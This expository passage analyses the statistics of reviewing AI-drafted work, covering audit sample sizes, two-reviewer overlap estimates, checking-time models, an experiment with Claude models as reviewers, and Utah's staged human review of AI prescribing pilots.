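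When a recheck finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. After *n* clean audits, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so 300 clean audits support a claim of "under 1%". The rule is a shortcut for the calculation behind the earlier sample of 119 claims. It works because the chance of *n* clean audits, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for an error rate *p*, falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*.

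With one error in 300 audits, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. To support "under 1%", the office would need 473 audits with no more than one error. It must also choose the number of audits in advance, because an office that starts again after every error will eventually get 300 clean audits in a row, even if its error rate is well above 1%.

The rule assumes that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor misses a fifth of them, 300 clean audits support only the claim that the error rate is under 1.25%. The 300 audits would also take 32 hours at 6.4 minutes each, the average time for a second nurse's check in Sydney.

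### Comparing what two reviewers found

When two people review the same drafts separately, the overlap between the errors each one finds gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors, the 24 that B found imply a total of 40:

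estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about 4 remain.

This works only if the errors A finds are a fair test of B, which they aren't when both reviewers miss the same things. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The lists and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the true total is 60 and 24 errors remain.

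Even partial overlap in what reviewers miss can make the estimate useless. In the earlier example with 50 errors, each reviewer misses 20% and the correlation *r* between their misses is 0.5. On average, each finds 40 errors, and 36 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 36, or about 44.4. Together the reviewers have already found 44, so the estimate suggests that almost no errors remain, although 6 do.

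The estimate can also be too high. If A checks sentences against the source while B looks for omissions, their lists will barely overlap. With only 5 errors in common, the formula would give 144. False alarms that only one reviewer raises also inflate the estimate, so someone should confirm each error before counting it. Because reviewers so often miss the same errors, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum when both looked for the same faults.

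### Testing whether a norm made the difference

Suppose a company asks staff to open every source that an AI draft cites. The simplest way to test whether this helps is to audit drafts from before and after the request. But, as with the court rules, better models could explain some or all of any improvement.

Introducing the norm to one team at a time helps separate the two causes. In this hypothetical example, better models cut errors by 5 per 1,000 claims each month, and the norm cuts them by another 10:

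| Errors per 1,000 claims | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, norm from month 2 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Team B, norm from month 3 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Team C, norm from month 4 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

Team A's count fell by 15 in month 2, but Teams B and C improved by 5 that month without the norm, so the norm accounts for only 10 of Team A's fall. A before-and-after count for Team A alone would overstate the effect by including all 15.

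The company should randomize the order in which teams adopt the norm, because if the most enthusiastic managers go first, their teams may improve for other reasons. Teams that are still waiting may hear about the norm and adopt it early, which would hide some of its effect. The norm may also take time to work, as the alerts at Penda did, so a month per team could be too short.

A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence of whether a checking step works. A company can't easily randomise a norm draft by draft, though, because someone who has learned to open the cited sources may keep doing so on drafts in the comparison group. The company has to randomise by person or team instead. An enforced step is easier to test, since software can require it for a random half of the drafts.

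When a study randomises people, 1,000 drafts from ten employees provide less information than 1,000 drafts from 1,000 employees. Lijo simulated studies with 16 workers and 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated every task as separate, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true answer only 88% of the time.

A trial must be much larger when errors are rare. A company would need about 900 independent claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a norm halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and about 9,400 if the norm halves it from 0.5% to 0.25%. A trial that measures catch rates with seeded errors can be far smaller. About 80 seeded errors per group are enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, although this wouldn't show that fewer real errors reach anyone.

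### What a check costs and what it prevents

The title *Counting the Bandages* refers to the efficiency expert Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging a cut. Lijo argues that claims about time saved with AI often leave out the comparable loss from errors that get through.

One way to decide whether to keep a second review is to calculate a break-even point. Suppose that dropping the review saves 6 minutes per draft and that blind audits then find one extra error per 100 drafts released. The office saves 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each extra error. If an error takes less than ten hours to correct, dropping the review saves time overall.

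Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0% of the time. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about one wrong answer for every four tasks. Using it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, which is true of few business mistakes.

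### How long to spend checking

Lijo's model treats checking as a search. A draft contains an error with probability *p*. If there is one, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, and each further minute finds a smaller share of the errors than the one before. Fixing an error takes *R* minutes, while an error that gets out costs *L* minutes. Checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above a threshold:

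p₀ = κ / (L − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(*p*/*p*₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *L* is 600 minutes, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts released with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
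| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that a better AI model saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the released work more accurate until the model's error rate falls below the threshold. This is because the reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute of checking, and that cutoff is the same however many errors the drafts contained at first.

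Making errors quicker to find improves the released work. If showing the source passage beside each claim cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%, and so would the share of drafts released with an error. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

In the model, it is also better to overestimate the AI's error rate than to underestimate it. If more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of its true value, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

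These figures depend on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one important error, there are no false alarms, and the reviewer knows the costs. Lijo found that the exact formula for checking time doesn't hold under other assumptions about how quickly reviewers find errors, but that trusting the AI too much still never leads reviewers to check more or release fewer errors.

### Reviewers who were told the wrong error rate

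Lijo used copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as reviewers to test the effect of misplaced trust. Each reviewed a brief with nine figures on three companies and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got out counted as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

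In the main comparison, 30% of 40 briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewers the true rate, they all checked, and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, 29 of the 40 checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. These percentages imply that the reviewers missed 9 of the 12 wrong figures.

The reviewers weren't careless. Most did what their instructions implied, since checking every figure wasn't worthwhile at a 3% error rate. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. When an added instruction said to treat the stated error rate as unverified, 17.5% of briefs still had a missed error, only two fewer briefs than without the instruction. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewing model described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

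People may respond differently, because they rarely know the exact costs and don't always do the arithmetic. But the experiment is directly relevant to organisations that use AI reviewers. If the instructions include a vendor's accuracy figure from a different type of work, the AI reviewer may skip checks that the real error rate would justify.

### When an organisation can stop reviewing

Under Lijo's rule, an organisation may skip review once it has shown that the error rate is below the threshold, *p*₀, above which checking is worthwhile. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3/*p*₀ audits of the same type of work, with no errors found. For a threshold of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts.

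The required number of clean audits grows quickly with the stakes. If an error loses the organisation 100 hours instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.08% and the organisation needs about 3,600 clean audits.

In one case in the experiment, review could have stopped. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. The threshold for a full check was 4.5%, and 67 clean audits would have been enough to show that the rate was below it. In a separate comparison, having Sonnet review Haiku's briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and the reviewer found nothing to correct. However, many of the 140 briefs used the same companies' accounts, so they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would.

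An organisation that stops reviewing should still audit a small random sample, because a model update can make the old audits out of date.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is reducing human review of an AI system in stages. In Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app. The system may then prescribe a skin treatment. It chooses from preapproved options and doesn't handle severe acne.

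| Stage | Human review | What a clean record would support |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Error rate under 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | Every prescription, afterwards | Error rate under 0.6%, counting all 500 patients |
| Later patients | A sample, afterwards | Depends on how many prescriptions the physician reviews |

Published accounts disagree on how prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each early prescription, daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. V101.1's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026) describes two physicians independently approving each early prescription, reviews at least weekly in the second stage, and a physician later reviewing 10% of prescriptions each month.

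V101.1 also reports the conditions for moving to the next stage, which include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement test is imprecise with 100 patients. A system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of passing. If the long-run disagreement rate is 5%, which exactly meets the standard, the system has a 38% chance of failing.

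The test for serious harm is weaker still. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case among 500 patients. This matters less for acne creams than for most drugs, because serious harm is unlikely, but the same numbers would be poor evidence for letting an AI system prescribe blood thinners.

The 95% figure is also an approval rate, which could be inflated if physicians see the AI's prescription before forming their own view. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors. An auditor could use this data to have dermatologists choose treatments for a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's choice.

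Doctronic's pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, started with more evidence. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 were free of errors, the error rate would probably be below 0.24%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says the requirement to review the first 250 renewals applies separately to each class of drug. This is sensible because a good record with one type of drug is weak evidence about another.

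In the last stage of the acne pilot, the number of reviews matters more than the percentage. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would take three months to reach 300 reviews. At 100 prescriptions a month, it would take two and a half years, but the pilot lasts only one year. Requiring a fixed number of reviews each month, or a review of every prescription in months with fewer prescriptions than that number, would avoid this problem.
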